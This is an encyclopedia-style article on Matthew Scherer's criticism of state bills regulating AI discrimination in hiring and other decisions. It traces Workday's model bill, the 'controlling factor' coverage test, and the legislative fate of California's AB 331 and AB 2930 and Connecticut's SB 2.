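# Matthew Scherer on AI discrimination bills in California, Connecticut and Virginia

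## Matthew Scherer and the bills he criticised

Matthew Scherer is an American lawyer who specialises in the regulation of artificial intelligence. From 2023 to 2025 he was among the leading critics of a family of closely related state bills on AI discrimination in hiring, housing, lending and similar decisions. He wanted laws on the subject. His objection was that business groups had shaped these ones before worker and consumer groups saw the text, and that the wording left companies free to decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. Four of the bills came from three states: AB 331 and AB 2930 in California, SB 2 in Connecticut and HB 2094 in Virginia. (AB and HB stand for Assembly Bill and House Bill, SB for Senate Bill.)

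Scherer represented both employers and employees as an employment lawyer, and spent several years as a judicial clerk and a county-level prosecutor, according to the Open Markets Institute's profile *Matt Scherer*. His early article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) examined why the autonomy of AI systems and the difficulty of controlling them create legal problems. He had joined the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington that campaigns for civil rights and civil liberties in the digital world, by July 2021, when IAPP's *‘Bossware’ threatens employee privacy, needs legislative action* (2021) summarised his op-ed on software that monitors employees.

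At the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Scherer led the workers' rights project. Its subjects included automated hiring tools, electronic surveillance and automated management, as he told a New York State Assembly hearing in *The Promise and the Peril of AI in the Workplace* (2023). His report *Regulating Robo-Bosses* (2024) surveyed bills on hiring software from the 2023 legislative sessions. Colorado appointed him to its AI Impact Task Force, according to a CDT email. He was still at CDT in October 2025 but had left by November 2026. The Nation's author page *Matthew Scherer* (2026) lists him as a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that opposes corporate monopoly, and as a resident for AI at the Roosevelt Institute. His fellowship is about what government should do instead of bailing companies out when the AI bubble bursts.

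### How software turns down a job applicant

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that makes, or helps to make, a decision about a person. In hiring, an ADS may read résumés, score recorded interviews or rank applicants. A January 2026 lawsuit against Eightfold AI, which sells ranking tools to large employers, describes how one such system allegedly works. According to the complaint, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), Eightfold compiles data about people from online sources, including their social media profiles. The software then predicts whether each applicant would fit the job and attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reviews the application, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The plaintiffs allege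 that applicants got no proper disclosure and no opportunity to correct mistakes. If they are right, an applicant ranked low by the software would see only an ordinary rejection.

These systems look for patterns in training data, the past examples from which the software learns. On a May 2024 CDT podcast, *Talking Tech with Grace Gedye and Matt Scherer On AI Governance*, Scherer described two ways they can become biased. One racial, ethnic or gender group may dominate the data, or the data may record biased human decisions. He said developers often make little effort to work out what makes somebody good at a particular job, so the software repeats the existing demographic pattern. He did not think this was easy to fix. Forcing a tool to select groups at equal rates can make it less accurate, or worse at finding the best candidates from the disadvantaged group.

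Applicants sometimes do interact with the software directly. In a 2025 talk with Grace Gedye, an AI policy analyst at the nonprofit Consumer Reports, Scherer described the case of D.K., whose supervisor had encouraged her to apply for a seasonal manager's job at the software company Intuit. As Gedye and Scherer recount in *Safeguards to Ensure that Artificial Intelligence is a Net Benefit to Consumers*, D.K. had to use a video interview platform from the vendor HireVue, which transcribes speech automatically. Such speech recognition tends to work less well for non-white speakers and for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. She asked for an accommodation and did not get one, according to a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union. Intuit turned her down, and the feedback advised her to "practice active listening". The case came to light because D.K. had to talk to the tool, which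 applicants never do with a résumé screener.

Without one, an applicant has to guess. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a large maker of human resources software, applied for a job at 12:55 one morning and was rejected 55 minutes later. The hour suggests that no person read the application, but the applicant cannot tell from it what the software measured. Workday says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that the company must face claims that its software unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies.

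Scherer suggests that the secrecy is deliberate. He and Gedye list reasons a company might prefer to keep quiet: workers and consumers dislike AI-driven decisions, disclosure invites scrutiny under civil rights law, and many of the tools do not work as intended, a failure outsiders can discover only if they know the tools exist.

### What the bills have in common

State legislators were in contact with one another when they wrote these bills, and the bills have a similar structure. According to *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a study for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, they regulate software used in a consequential decision, meaning one with large effects on a person's life. The bills usually cover decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, essential government services, health care, insurance and legal services. California's AB 2930 also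 covered utilities, criminal sentencing and parole, adoption and voting. Some bills use the term "automated decision tool" and others "high-risk AI system", but both terms mean an ADS used for such decisions.

Next comes the coverage test, the clause that fixes how much a system must influence a decision before the law applies. Rice and colleagues call this the most debated element of all, and they arrange the wordings by how much influence each requires:

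| Wording | How much influence it requires | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| "facilitating" a decision | least | early draft privacy rules in California |
| "substantial factor" | a middle level | Connecticut's SB 2, then Colorado's law |
| "controlling factor" | most | California's AB 331, which left the term undefined |

Industry representatives object that the broadest wording could cover calculators and Excel spreadsheets. Civil rights groups object that a company can avoid being covered by the narrowest wording if it has an employee rubber-stamp whatever the software recommends. Rice and colleagues found that neither side supported the middle wording.

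A company covered by the law has duties that depend on its role. The developer builds the system, and must test it and hand over documentation. The deployer is the company or agency that uses the system on people, and its duties are mainly to notify those people and monitor results. The duties are split because an employer that buys a screening tool cannot see how the vendor trained it, and the vendor usually cannot see what happens once the employer starts using it.

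These duties are meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", the bills' term for unlawful or unjustified differences in treatment or outcome that an automated system causes. The term overlaps with disparate impact, an older idea in civil rights law. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, and employment law forbids such practices unless the needs of the job justify them. Some bills prohibit discriminatory systems outright, while others impose only a duty of reasonable care, sometimes with a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a company is presumed to have taken care unless the other side proves otherwise. Scherer thought a duty of care was a step backwards. In *Transparency and Accountability in AI-Driven Decisions* (2024), his slides for the Colorado task force, he pointed out that American law already prohibits discrimination whether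 or not anyone took care to avoid it, and that one biased system could violate the rights of thousands or millions of people.

The main tool for catching such bias is the impact assessment, a written review of a system's risks. It describes how the software figures in a decision, what data it collects, how it might discriminate and what safeguards the company has put in place. The company may carry out the review itself, whereas an independent audit would be done by an outside party with full access and no financial stake in the result. Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues reported in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (2024) that the Colorado and Connecticut bills of 2024 did not require companies to submit their assessments routinely to the government. Companies had to tell the state attorney general if they found discrimination, but no government body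 or independent organisation would test the systems. Labour unions and academics disliked this reliance on self-reporting. The California Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, opposed its state's bill because it feared that assessments could become public in litigation.

People get notice that a company is using an ADS on them. Stronger versions add an explanation after a refusal, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal.

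Enforcement falls mostly to the state attorney general. Some bills include a right to cure, a period in which a company caught breaking the law can fix the breach and avoid a penalty. Most lack a private right of action, which would let a harmed person sue without waiting for a public official. Workday endorsed California's bill after legislators removed that right, arguing that private suits would leave the questions to judges with little technical expertise and produce inconsistent rules. Sorelle Friedler, a professor at Haverford College who studies AI bias, told Bedayn and colleagues that Americans generally assert their rights by suing.

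None of the four bills became law:

- AB 331 (California, 2023) died in the Assembly without a floor vote.
- AB 2930 (California, 2024) passed the Assembly but lapsed without a final vote in the Senate.
- SB 2 (Connecticut, 2024) passed the Senate, and the House never voted on it.
- HB 2094 (Virginia, 2025) passed both chambers, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

Colorado enacted a broad law of this type in May 2024, drawing on Connecticut's text. Gedye and Scherer counted 18 similar bills across the country in 2025, and no governor had signed one at the time of their talk. Legislators were by then turning to narrower measures focused on disclosure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025). MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) reported that Colorado and Connecticut both passed laws in 2026 requiring employers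 to tell job applicants about automated decision-making, emphasising disclosure rather than bias audits or risk assessments.

### Scherer's position in 2024

In April 2024, while several of the bills were advancing, Scherer and Gedye published an op-ed in Politico Magazine, "Are These States About to Make a Big Mistake on AI?" On the podcast the following month, Scherer said he was glad that state legislators were paying attention. But he was troubled that public interest groups had not helped to write the bills advancing fastest, and that the debate had tilted towards proposals supported by technology companies and business groups. He accepted that industry was a major stakeholder and should be included, but objected that labour and consumer groups had little or no say in the first drafts and could only react afterwards.

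Legislators had introduced so many AI bills that year, more than 400, that Scherer worried some would pass before he or Gedye noticed them. Gedye added that a group that finds a bill a couple of weeks before passage can improve very little of it. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator behind SB 2, responded to the charge of industry authorship. He told Bedayn and colleagues that people from industry, academia and civil society had all contributed, and that industry was spending money to defeat the legislation. But a trade group may influence a draft and still prefer no law at all.

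Scherer did not reject all of the bills. He placed Colorado's law "right on the border" of acceptable because its sponsors had taken criticism from public interest groups seriously, and he said those groups disagreed about whether it was acceptable. He thought AB 2930 had somewhat stronger enforcement but let companies avoid its disclosure requirements far too easily. He set out what he wanted instead most clearly in the 2025 talk with Gedye. They asked for direct notice of what a system measures, how it measures it, where its data comes from and what part it plays in the decision. They also wanted a broad definition of covered systems, impact assessments that look for violations of labour and consumer law as well as civil rights law, a right to an explanation and to human review, and preferably a private right of action.

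### Why disclosure has to come before evidence

These demands rest on the argument that disclosure has to come before evidence of the tools' effects. Scherer said on the podcast that after Colorado passed its law, industry groups told him its disclosure requirements went too far and that legislators should first wait to see how the tools affected people. He called this a catch-22, because nobody can measure a system's effects without knowing which companies use it and on whom, and companies do not volunteer that information.

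The best support for this comes from cases where outsiders could examine the systems. Gedye described tenant-screening software that confused applicants with people of the same or a similar name who had criminal records, so landlords rejected them. The errors came to light because consumer credit law already let those applicants find and challenge them. Scherer gave the Colorado task force two medical examples. Researchers found racial bias in a health care algorithm that affected millions of patients, and a widely adopted sepsis-prediction tool turned out to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. He stressed that outsiders rarely get such access.

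A handful of exposed failures cannot show how often hiring or housing software goes wrong, and the failures that people hear about are probably not typical. But Scherer's argument needs only the claim that people outside the companies generally cannot work out the failure rate, and the examples are persuasive on that point. Whistleblowers, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers do uncover some problems. For example, internal documents and former executives revealed that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Such discoveries depend on luck and on someone's willingness to talk.

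The argument also covers only part of what Scherer wanted. It supports disclosure but does not settle whether a state should require impact assessments or ban particular tools. He made the same point on the podcast, calling transparency the "bare minimum" that policymakers need before they can make well-informed choices about impact assessments, personality tests or facial analysis in hiring. He did not agree, however, that it was too early for bans. Companies reply that disclosure brings lawsuits and exposes trade secrets. Scherer answered that vendors routinely give prospective clients the same information he wanted applicants to have. That weakens the trade-secret objection but does not fully answer it, since a client can sign a confidentiality agreement and a job applicant generally does not.

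Scherer thought a disclosure rule could be no more effective than the test that decides which software it covers. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits and notices for certain hiring software, but only where the software largely takes over the decision. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, according to Rice and colleagues. Scherer told the Colorado task force that companies had almost totally ignored the law. The count alone does not prove that, because some of those employers may have used no such software, and others may have honestly judged that theirs fell outside the definition. But an employer that wrongly exempts itself also publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot distinguish it from one the law does not cover.

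## California's AB 331 and AB 2930, and who drafted the common text

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, introduced AB 331 in January 2023. It never reached a floor vote, but legislators in other states borrowed from it. In *California could pass AI rules, but what do they actually say?*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan called it the "common ancestor" of AB 2930, the Colorado law and Connecticut's failed bill. Scherer alleged that industry wrote the common text, and whether he is right therefore depends a good deal on what happened in California.

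### What changed between 2023 and 2024

Two Assembly committees approved AB 331, but the Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills would cost the state, held it back. Bauer-Kahan revived it in February 2024 as AB 2930, keeping most of its duties. The bill required annual impact assessments, and companies had to put a named employee in charge of managing the risk of discrimination. If software alone made a decision about someone, that person could ask for a different process, if that was technically feasible.

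AB 2930 had weaker enforcement provisions than AB 331. The changes appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024), the staff analysis for AB 2930's first hearing. The bill dropped AB 331's provision letting individuals sue a deployer that broke the law. It also required companies to give the state's Civil Rights Department an impact assessment only if the department asked, whereas AB 331 had required them to send every assessment within 60 days of finishing it. The department could no longer share assessments with other agencies, and the committee's staff wrote that it was unclear how prosecutors were meant to support a discrimination claim.

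Ending routine submission was probably the more serious loss for anyone who shared Scherer's view of disclosure. Routine filing would have given the state a running record of which companies used which systems. A department that must request each document first needs a reason to suspect a company, and outsiders seldom have one.

Cheddar reported in 2024 that the bill returned with the support of Workday and Microsoft after Bauer-Kahan dropped the submission requirement. That sequence suggests a concession to the two companies but does not prove one. Much of the business world still opposed the bill. The *CA AB 2930 Coalition Opposition Letter* (2024), published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, thanked Bauer-Kahan for "many of the critical changes" since AB 331 but objected to the bill's sweeping scope.

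### CDT's demands and Scherer's verdict

CDT was one of fifteen worker, consumer and civil rights organisations that wrote to Bauer-Kahan on 3 April 2024, offering support if she amended the bill (Consumer Reports, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2024). CDT signed as an organisation, and Scherer's name is not on the letter. The groups asked her to restore the right to sue and the routine filing of assessments, and to have independent auditors carry them out. They also wanted to replace "controlling factor" with "contributing factor", because they thought the existing test would let companies avoid the law altogether.

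The groups also objected to several easily missed details of the bill. An employer could start using a tool on 3 January 2025 and not finish assessing it until 2 January 2026. Applicants would get a "plain language description" of the tool beforehand but no explanation after a rejection. The right to a different process covered only decisions made "solely" by software, so an employer could avoid it by having a person approve each result. The groups opposed the 45-day right to cure as well, citing California's consumer privacy law, which had a similar provision and produced one enforcement action in its first four years. That provision may have limited enforcement, though a new law may see little enforcement for other reasons, such as a shortage of staff.

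At the April hearing Bauer-Kahan offered to replace "controlling factor" with "substantial factor". She did not want to cover an algorithm whose part in a decision was too small to change the outcome. She also proposed letting the Civil Rights Department sue companies itself and pass assessments to prosecutors.

Scherer was still dissatisfied in late May, when he said on the Center for Democracy & Technology podcast that AB 2930 was a "cousin" of the Colorado law but lacked many of the improvements Colorado's sponsors had made before passage. He credited the bill with stronger enforcement but said companies could get out of its disclosure requirements "way too easily". He did not say which clauses he meant, but one candidate is a condition, kept in the April amendments, that limited the law to systems "specifically developed and marketed" for consequential decisions or specifically modified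 for them. The coalition had warned that a vendor could avoid coverage by putting a disclaimer in its marketing material.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024) describes the 24 June version of the bill, which no longer contained that condition. The bill now defined a substantial factor as anything "capable of altering the outcome" of the process. This is close to the "contributing factor" the groups had wanted, since even a minor score can change a close decision. Deployers would have to tell people which characteristics a system measured and how. After a decision, they would have to explain the main reasons for it and let people correct wrong data. New systems would need an assessment before use, although a deployer could often rely on the developer's.

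The groups did not get independent auditors, routine filing or the right to sue, and the right to cure remained. CDT and most of the coalition nevertheless moved to full support. Consumer Reports said it had switched because Bauer-Kahan strengthened the bill. Workday and Microsoft were registered supporters in April but not in July. Some public interest groups opposed AB 2930, including the American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliate and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group. The foundation had argued in April that a single set of standards could not suit so many kinds of decision.

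### How AB 2930 ended

The Assembly passed AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14, but in August the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment. The amended text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024), kept hiring, termination, pay, promotion and the automated allocation of tasks, and removed the other listed fields, including housing, health care and voting. The amendments also removed government agencies from the bill and left enforcement to the Civil Rights Department alone. Zweifel-Keegan relayed a suggestion from Bloomberg that the amendments were meant to reduce the bill's cost.

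In April, the coalition had asked that the bill cover hiring but leave the management of existing employees to separate legislation written with unions. The amended bill instead covered both and dropped nearly everything else.

The table shows how the main terms changed. Its last column is based on the final text in AGORA's archive copy, *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)* (2024).

| | AB 331 (2023) | AB 2930 in February 2024 | AB 2930 in late August 2024 |
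|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | "controlling factor" | "controlling factor" | "substantial factor" |
| Decisions covered | many sectors | many sectors | employment only |
| Impact assessments | sent to the state within 60 days | on request, within 7 days | on request, within 30 days |
| Right of individuals to sue | yes | no | no |

According to a CalMatters article carried by KQED, Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill after the Senate committee narrowed it and said she would bring a stronger one the next year. The article also reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the technology companies that lobbied against the bill, and that nearly 100 companies from other industries opposed it, including Pfizer and the dating app company Bumble. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reported that a senator moved the bill to the inactive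 file on 31 August, about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned.

### Workday's model bill

The best evidence for Scherer's charge that industry wrote the text is Suzanne Smalley's March 2024 investigation for The Record, *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. It drew partly on a draft bill, marked confidential, that Workday had written as a model for legislators in several states to adapt. Smalley found that the draft's language closely resembled central parts of bills introduced that January and February in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. The sentence limiting the law to tools "specifically developed and marketed" to be the controlling factor in a decision appeared in at least six states' bills, with very slight differences in wording.

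Workday openly acknowledged its part in California. Bauer-Kahan's press release announcing AB 2930 quoted Chandler Morse, the company's vice president for corporate affairs, who said Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Maroney, SB 2's sponsor, told Smalley that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill. Workday denied lobbying on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, though the wording appeared in both states. Legislators may have copied it from one another.

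The model bill called for impact assessments, which Workday's spokesperson called a "tried and tested tool", but not independent audits. Scherer objected to the conflicts of interest in self-assessment, but he told Smalley that the ways to avoid notifying workers and consumers were "the overarching No. 1 problem with all of these bills". Workday's spokesperson pointed out that the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance in California. But the Assembly committee's staff had heard that the department lacked the people and money even to hold the enforcement hearings that AB 2930 required.

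Workday and its allies had a respectable argument for a common text. Shavers wanted legislators to cooperate so that companies would not face conflicting rules in different states. Morse told Maryland legislators that without a common model the regulatory effort might "collapse under its own weight". A vendor that sells the same hiring software across the country has good reason to want one set of definitions, and smaller vendors perhaps have more. But this is a reason for states to agree on a text, not a reason to choose a particular one, and a uniform law could just as well include audits and a right to sue. The push for uniformity makes writing the first draft more valuable, which is why Scherer minded so much about who took part at that stage.

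### The text comparison by the ACLU and Brown University

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, later tested The Record's finding by computer in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*. They collected 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. They split each bill into sentences and compared those of at least ten words with the sentences of three model bills: Workday's, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes templates for state legislators. Software scored each pair of sentences for similarity, based on how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's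 sentences scored 80% or more.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Of the nine bills that matched Workday's model, three came from Illinois, two from California, and one each from New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington. Pham and colleagues concluded that they had largely replicated The Record's findings, with the notable exception of Connecticut's SB 2, which fell below the threshold. They also added the Oklahoma bill, which Smalley had not listed.

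This does not rule out borrowing in SB 2. The researchers used only the latest version of each bill, so wording that legislators copied at the start and later amended away would not show up. They also trimmed bills longer than 5,000 words to the passages around certain keywords, which could have removed matching sentences. And the ten-sentence rule could easily miss the kind of borrowing that worried Scherer most, because a coverage test can be a single sentence, which a legislator could copy word for word without bringing the bill near the threshold. Smalley's reporting is better evidence about the early text of SB 2 than the computer analysis. She looked at the bill early in 2024 and reported that key language matched Workday's model nearly verbatim, and Maroney confirmed that he had received the model.

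Pham and colleagues suggested that press coverage and advocacy might partly explain the drop in 2025. They may be right, but the figures are small and the last period covers only three and a half months. Colorado had also enacted its law by then, which gave legislators another template. The number of related bills kept growing, to 18 by Gedye and Scherer's count, while their resemblance to Workday's draft faded.

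### The multistate working group

Maroney had also convened a working group of legislators from many states to keep their AI bills consistent. He had earlier used the same group to spread a model for data privacy laws that Smalley described as friendly to industry. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group on 1 March 2024. By then legislators had introduced all six bills in The Record's comparison, so the presentation cannot be the source of their wording, though earlier contacts might be.

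Critics on the right instead put the Future of Privacy Forum, which published the study by Rice and colleagues, at the centre of this group. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, accused the Forum of "hiding" its work to shape AI policy while it received federal grants, according to *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*, an article posted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In January 2025 R Street's Adam Thierer publicly asked the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, about its part in promoting the bills. Polonetsky described the Forum as a "neutral facilitator". A month later he announced that it was leaving the working group because it wanted people to keep seeing it as politically neutral.

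Thierer and Scherer objected to the group's work for nearly opposite reasons. R Street feared that the bills would burden developers and slow innovation, whereas Scherer feared that companies would find them too easy to avoid. Their accounts of who was responsible are still compatible, because a nonprofit can organise the meetings while a company supplies the draft. R Street itself reported that Workday actively endorsed the group's efforts.

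### Did industry write the loopholes?

Scherer's complaint that the proposals were "primarily written by industry groups" combines three claims: the bills shared text, industry wrote it, and industry authorship produced the loopholes. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

It is well established that the bills shared text. Smalley and researchers from the ACLU and Brown found the overlap by different methods, and legislators acknowledged it.

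Industry plainly wrote some of the text. Workday had a draft, sent it to at least one sponsor and took credit for contributing to AB 2930. It is harder to show that California's text was "primarily written" by industry, because similarity between two documents does not show which came first. AB 331 already used "controlling factor" in January 2023, over a year before The Record published its findings, and Smalley did not report when Workday wrote its draft. Workday may have been circulating the wording by 2022, or its lawyers may have taken it from AB 331. The Assembly committee's staff traced AB 2930's principles to the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022, but those principles are not statutory language. A dated copy of the model bill, or Bauer-Kahan's correspondence from 2022, would do much to settle the question.

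The evidence that the loopholes came from Workday is fairly good for the coverage test. Workday's model contained the restrictive sentence, the company defended it in public, and it spread to several states in nearly the same words. However, New York City's hiring law also has a narrow coverage test, which suggests that legislators can arrive at one without this template. The evidence is weaker for the other defects. AB 331 had the same coverage test but still gave people a right to sue and required companies to file their assessments, so those protections disappeared for some separate reason. Workday may have pressed for the change, or Bauer-Kahan, who had just lost a bill in the Appropriations Committee, may have wanted one that could pass.

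The later history of AB 2930 is also some evidence that the first draft doesn't decide everything. Within about four months of the bill's introduction, public interest groups had helped remove the "controlling factor" test and the marketing condition. But that took fifteen organisations working on one bill in one state, while legislators in about ten states were considering similar bills. Scherer's point that these groups always have to catch up holds even if he somewhat overstates his account of the authorship.

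### California's later bills

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which returned to the broad scope of her earlier bills. It would have required companies and government agencies to notify people when they used an ADS for a consequential decision, and would have let people correct and appeal the results. The bill passed the Assembly and two Senate committees, according to LAist. On 12 September 2025, she postponed the final vote to continue talks with Governor Gavin Newsom's office and made AB 1018 a two-year bill, so it could return in 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) called this a pause and "not a retreat". A month later, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a separate bill on automated management at work.

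Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay of AB 1018 partly to technology companies' concerns. StateScoop reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association for large software companies, led the campaign against the bill. In April 2024 the association had registered as willing to support AB 2930 if Bauer-Kahan amended it, and one of its vice presidents had said its members generally favoured impact assessments.

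## Connecticut's SB 2: the loopholes and the replacement text Scherer proposed

Scherer's side put forward its most detailed alternative to the common text in response to Connecticut's SB 2. On 29 February 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) submitted 14 pages of testimony to the legislature's General Law Committee, with substitute wording for most of the clauses it criticised. CDT testified as an organisation and named Scherer as its contact, so he presumably wrote or oversaw much of the testimony. CDT credited Maroney with a great deal of effort but urged the committee to delay the bill, into the following session if necessary, rather than pass one that confused or undermined existing civil rights law.

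### The "controlling factor" test

The text then before the committee, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), placed most of its duties on companies that built or used "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if, once in use, it made a consequential decision or was "a controlling factor" in making one. The bill did not define "controlling factor".

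CDT mainly objected that companies could exempt themselves by saying that people have the final word. Companies that use these tools say this even when those people simply accept the software's recommendation, and vendors almost always describe their products as aids to human judgement. An exempt company need not tell anyone that it uses the tool, so applicants and regulators would not know about the tool and could not dispute the exemption. Scherer told The Record that the test created "a loophole that swallows the entire law".

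CDT also argued from civil rights law, which generally covers any decision that an unlawful factor influenced. It saw no reason to hold software to a lower standard. CDT's practical objection holds without this comparison, which is imperfect. The civil rights rule determines who is liable for discrimination, while the test in SB 2 determined who had to write assessments and send notices. An exempt tool would still have been subject to ordinary discrimination law.

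CDT wanted the law to cover any system that "makes, or assists in making," a consequential decision. Suppose a Hartford employer receives 400 applications. Software scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads the top 30 and decides whom to interview. Under the February text, the employer can say that the recruiter decides and the software only sorts the applications. It then owes the applicants nothing, and 370 of them get an ordinary rejection although nobody opened their résumés. A court might well find that the score controlled the outcome for those 370, but an ordinary rejection gives them no reason to sue. Under CDT's wording, the employer couldn't make that argument, because sorting the applications assists the recruiter. Every applicant would learn of the score beforehand, and could correct an error such as misread employment dates.

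CDT also warned about marketing disclaimers, a warning the California coalition repeated that April. For the notice and assessment duties, this was less of a danger in February than CDT suggested, because the definition of a high-risk system depended on how a company actually used the system. The words "specifically developed and marketed" appeared only in a second, overlapping definition. CDT wanted to remove the "controlling factor" test from both definitions and merge them. A later substitute from the Connecticut General Assembly (2024) put the marketing condition into the definition of a high-risk system, which made the danger CDT had warned about much more serious.

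Workday defended the test, telling The Record that the law should separate decisions that AI controls from those where "an informed human is in the loop" and remains accountable. The distinction matters because a recruiter who reads every résumé and treats the score as one opinion among several can catch the software's mistakes. But outsiders cannot tell whether the recruiter does this, and the recruiter may not know either. A year later, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) told Connecticut legislators that people underestimate how much AI systems influence them. An employer could therefore wrongly claim the exemption in good faith. Legislators could have kept Workday's distinction but required companies to file their reasons for claiming the exemption. SB 2 made companies prove that they qualified for certain other exemptions, such as one for preventing fraud, but it had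 no such rule for the coverage test.

### The evidence from New York City

CDT cited New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, as a warning. The law requires an independent auditor to test hiring software for racial and gender bias every year. But the city's rules apply the law only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different obligations.

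For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell students to look for the audits and notices as a job applicant would. They drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites, but did not apply for jobs. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

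CDT told the committee that few companies were producing the audits and disclosures the law "required". Wright and colleagues were more careful, coining the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law. They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers may also have ignored the law because they did not expect the city to enforce it. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department responsible. That department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's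 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

In New York, the effect of a narrow coverage test can't be separated from that of weak enforcement. New York's experience also doesn't show how many companies would have exempted themselves from SB 2, which was worded differently, covered many more kinds of decision and gave enforcement to a state attorney general. But it does support CDT's catch-22 argument. Even with 155 investigators, Wright and colleagues could not work out how many employers were breaking the law, because the employers decided whether it applied to them.

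### Would "assists in making" cover too much?

In April 2024, CBIA, the state's main business lobby, described SB 2's rules as "sweeping" in *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), although the bill still had the "controlling factor" test. CBIA may have been thinking of the bill's other parts, but its reaction suggests that Scherer was too sure that companies would all exempt themselves. A cautious company might not want to rely on an undefined phrase to avoid the bill's rules.

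A broader test raises the industry objection about calculators and spreadsheets again. CDT's one safeguard was that the system still had to be an AI system, meaning one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A spreadsheet that adds up interview marks probably does not do that, but a transcription program probably does, and so does a chatbot that a manager asks to summarise a reference letter. Under CDT's full proposal, the manager's company would then need an independent audit, an individual explanation for each applicant and an alternative process for anyone who objected, which is a lot to ask of a small firm that used a chatbot once.

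Legislators can solve part of this problem by listing exclusions. The Connecticut General Assembly's SB 435, *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), covered any process that "makes, assists in making or is used in the course of making" an employment decision. It excluded spreadsheets, calculators, spam filters and similar software unless they made the decision themselves. The chatbot would still be covered. It might be better to use a broad test for notices, which cost little, and a narrower one for audits. SB 435 did nearly the reverse, requiring an audit of every covered process but an explanation only where the software could have changed the outcome.

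### Notice, explanation and opting out

SB 2 required a company to tell people that it was using a high-risk system, what the system was for and what kind of decision it would inform. The company also had to give its contact details and a plain-language description of the system's human and automated parts. It could provide all this in any "clear and readily available" manner. CDT thought the description too vague to show whether a tool had violated anyone's rights.

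Under CDT's replacement text, the employer would have had to give the Hartford applicants a notice explaining which characteristics the software measured, how, and why they mattered for the job. The notice would also have covered the data and its sources, the system's logic and outputs, and the results of the latest impact assessment. The employer would have had to send it directly where possible, and in every language spoken by at least 1% of the state's population. CDT accepted that developers could withhold trade secrets, but it wanted to narrow the exemption for any "confidential or proprietary information" because a company could apply that label to almost anything.

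The February text required no explanation after a decision. CDT proposed that within 14 days of using a tool, a company should explain the main factors behind the decision and the tool's part in it, and let the person submit corrections. A company that could not do this accurately could not use the tool. CDT presented this as part of the right to an explanation, but it would in effect ban some software. Companies could not use a model for hiring or lending if it ranked people by patterns its own developers could not explain, however well it predicted performance.

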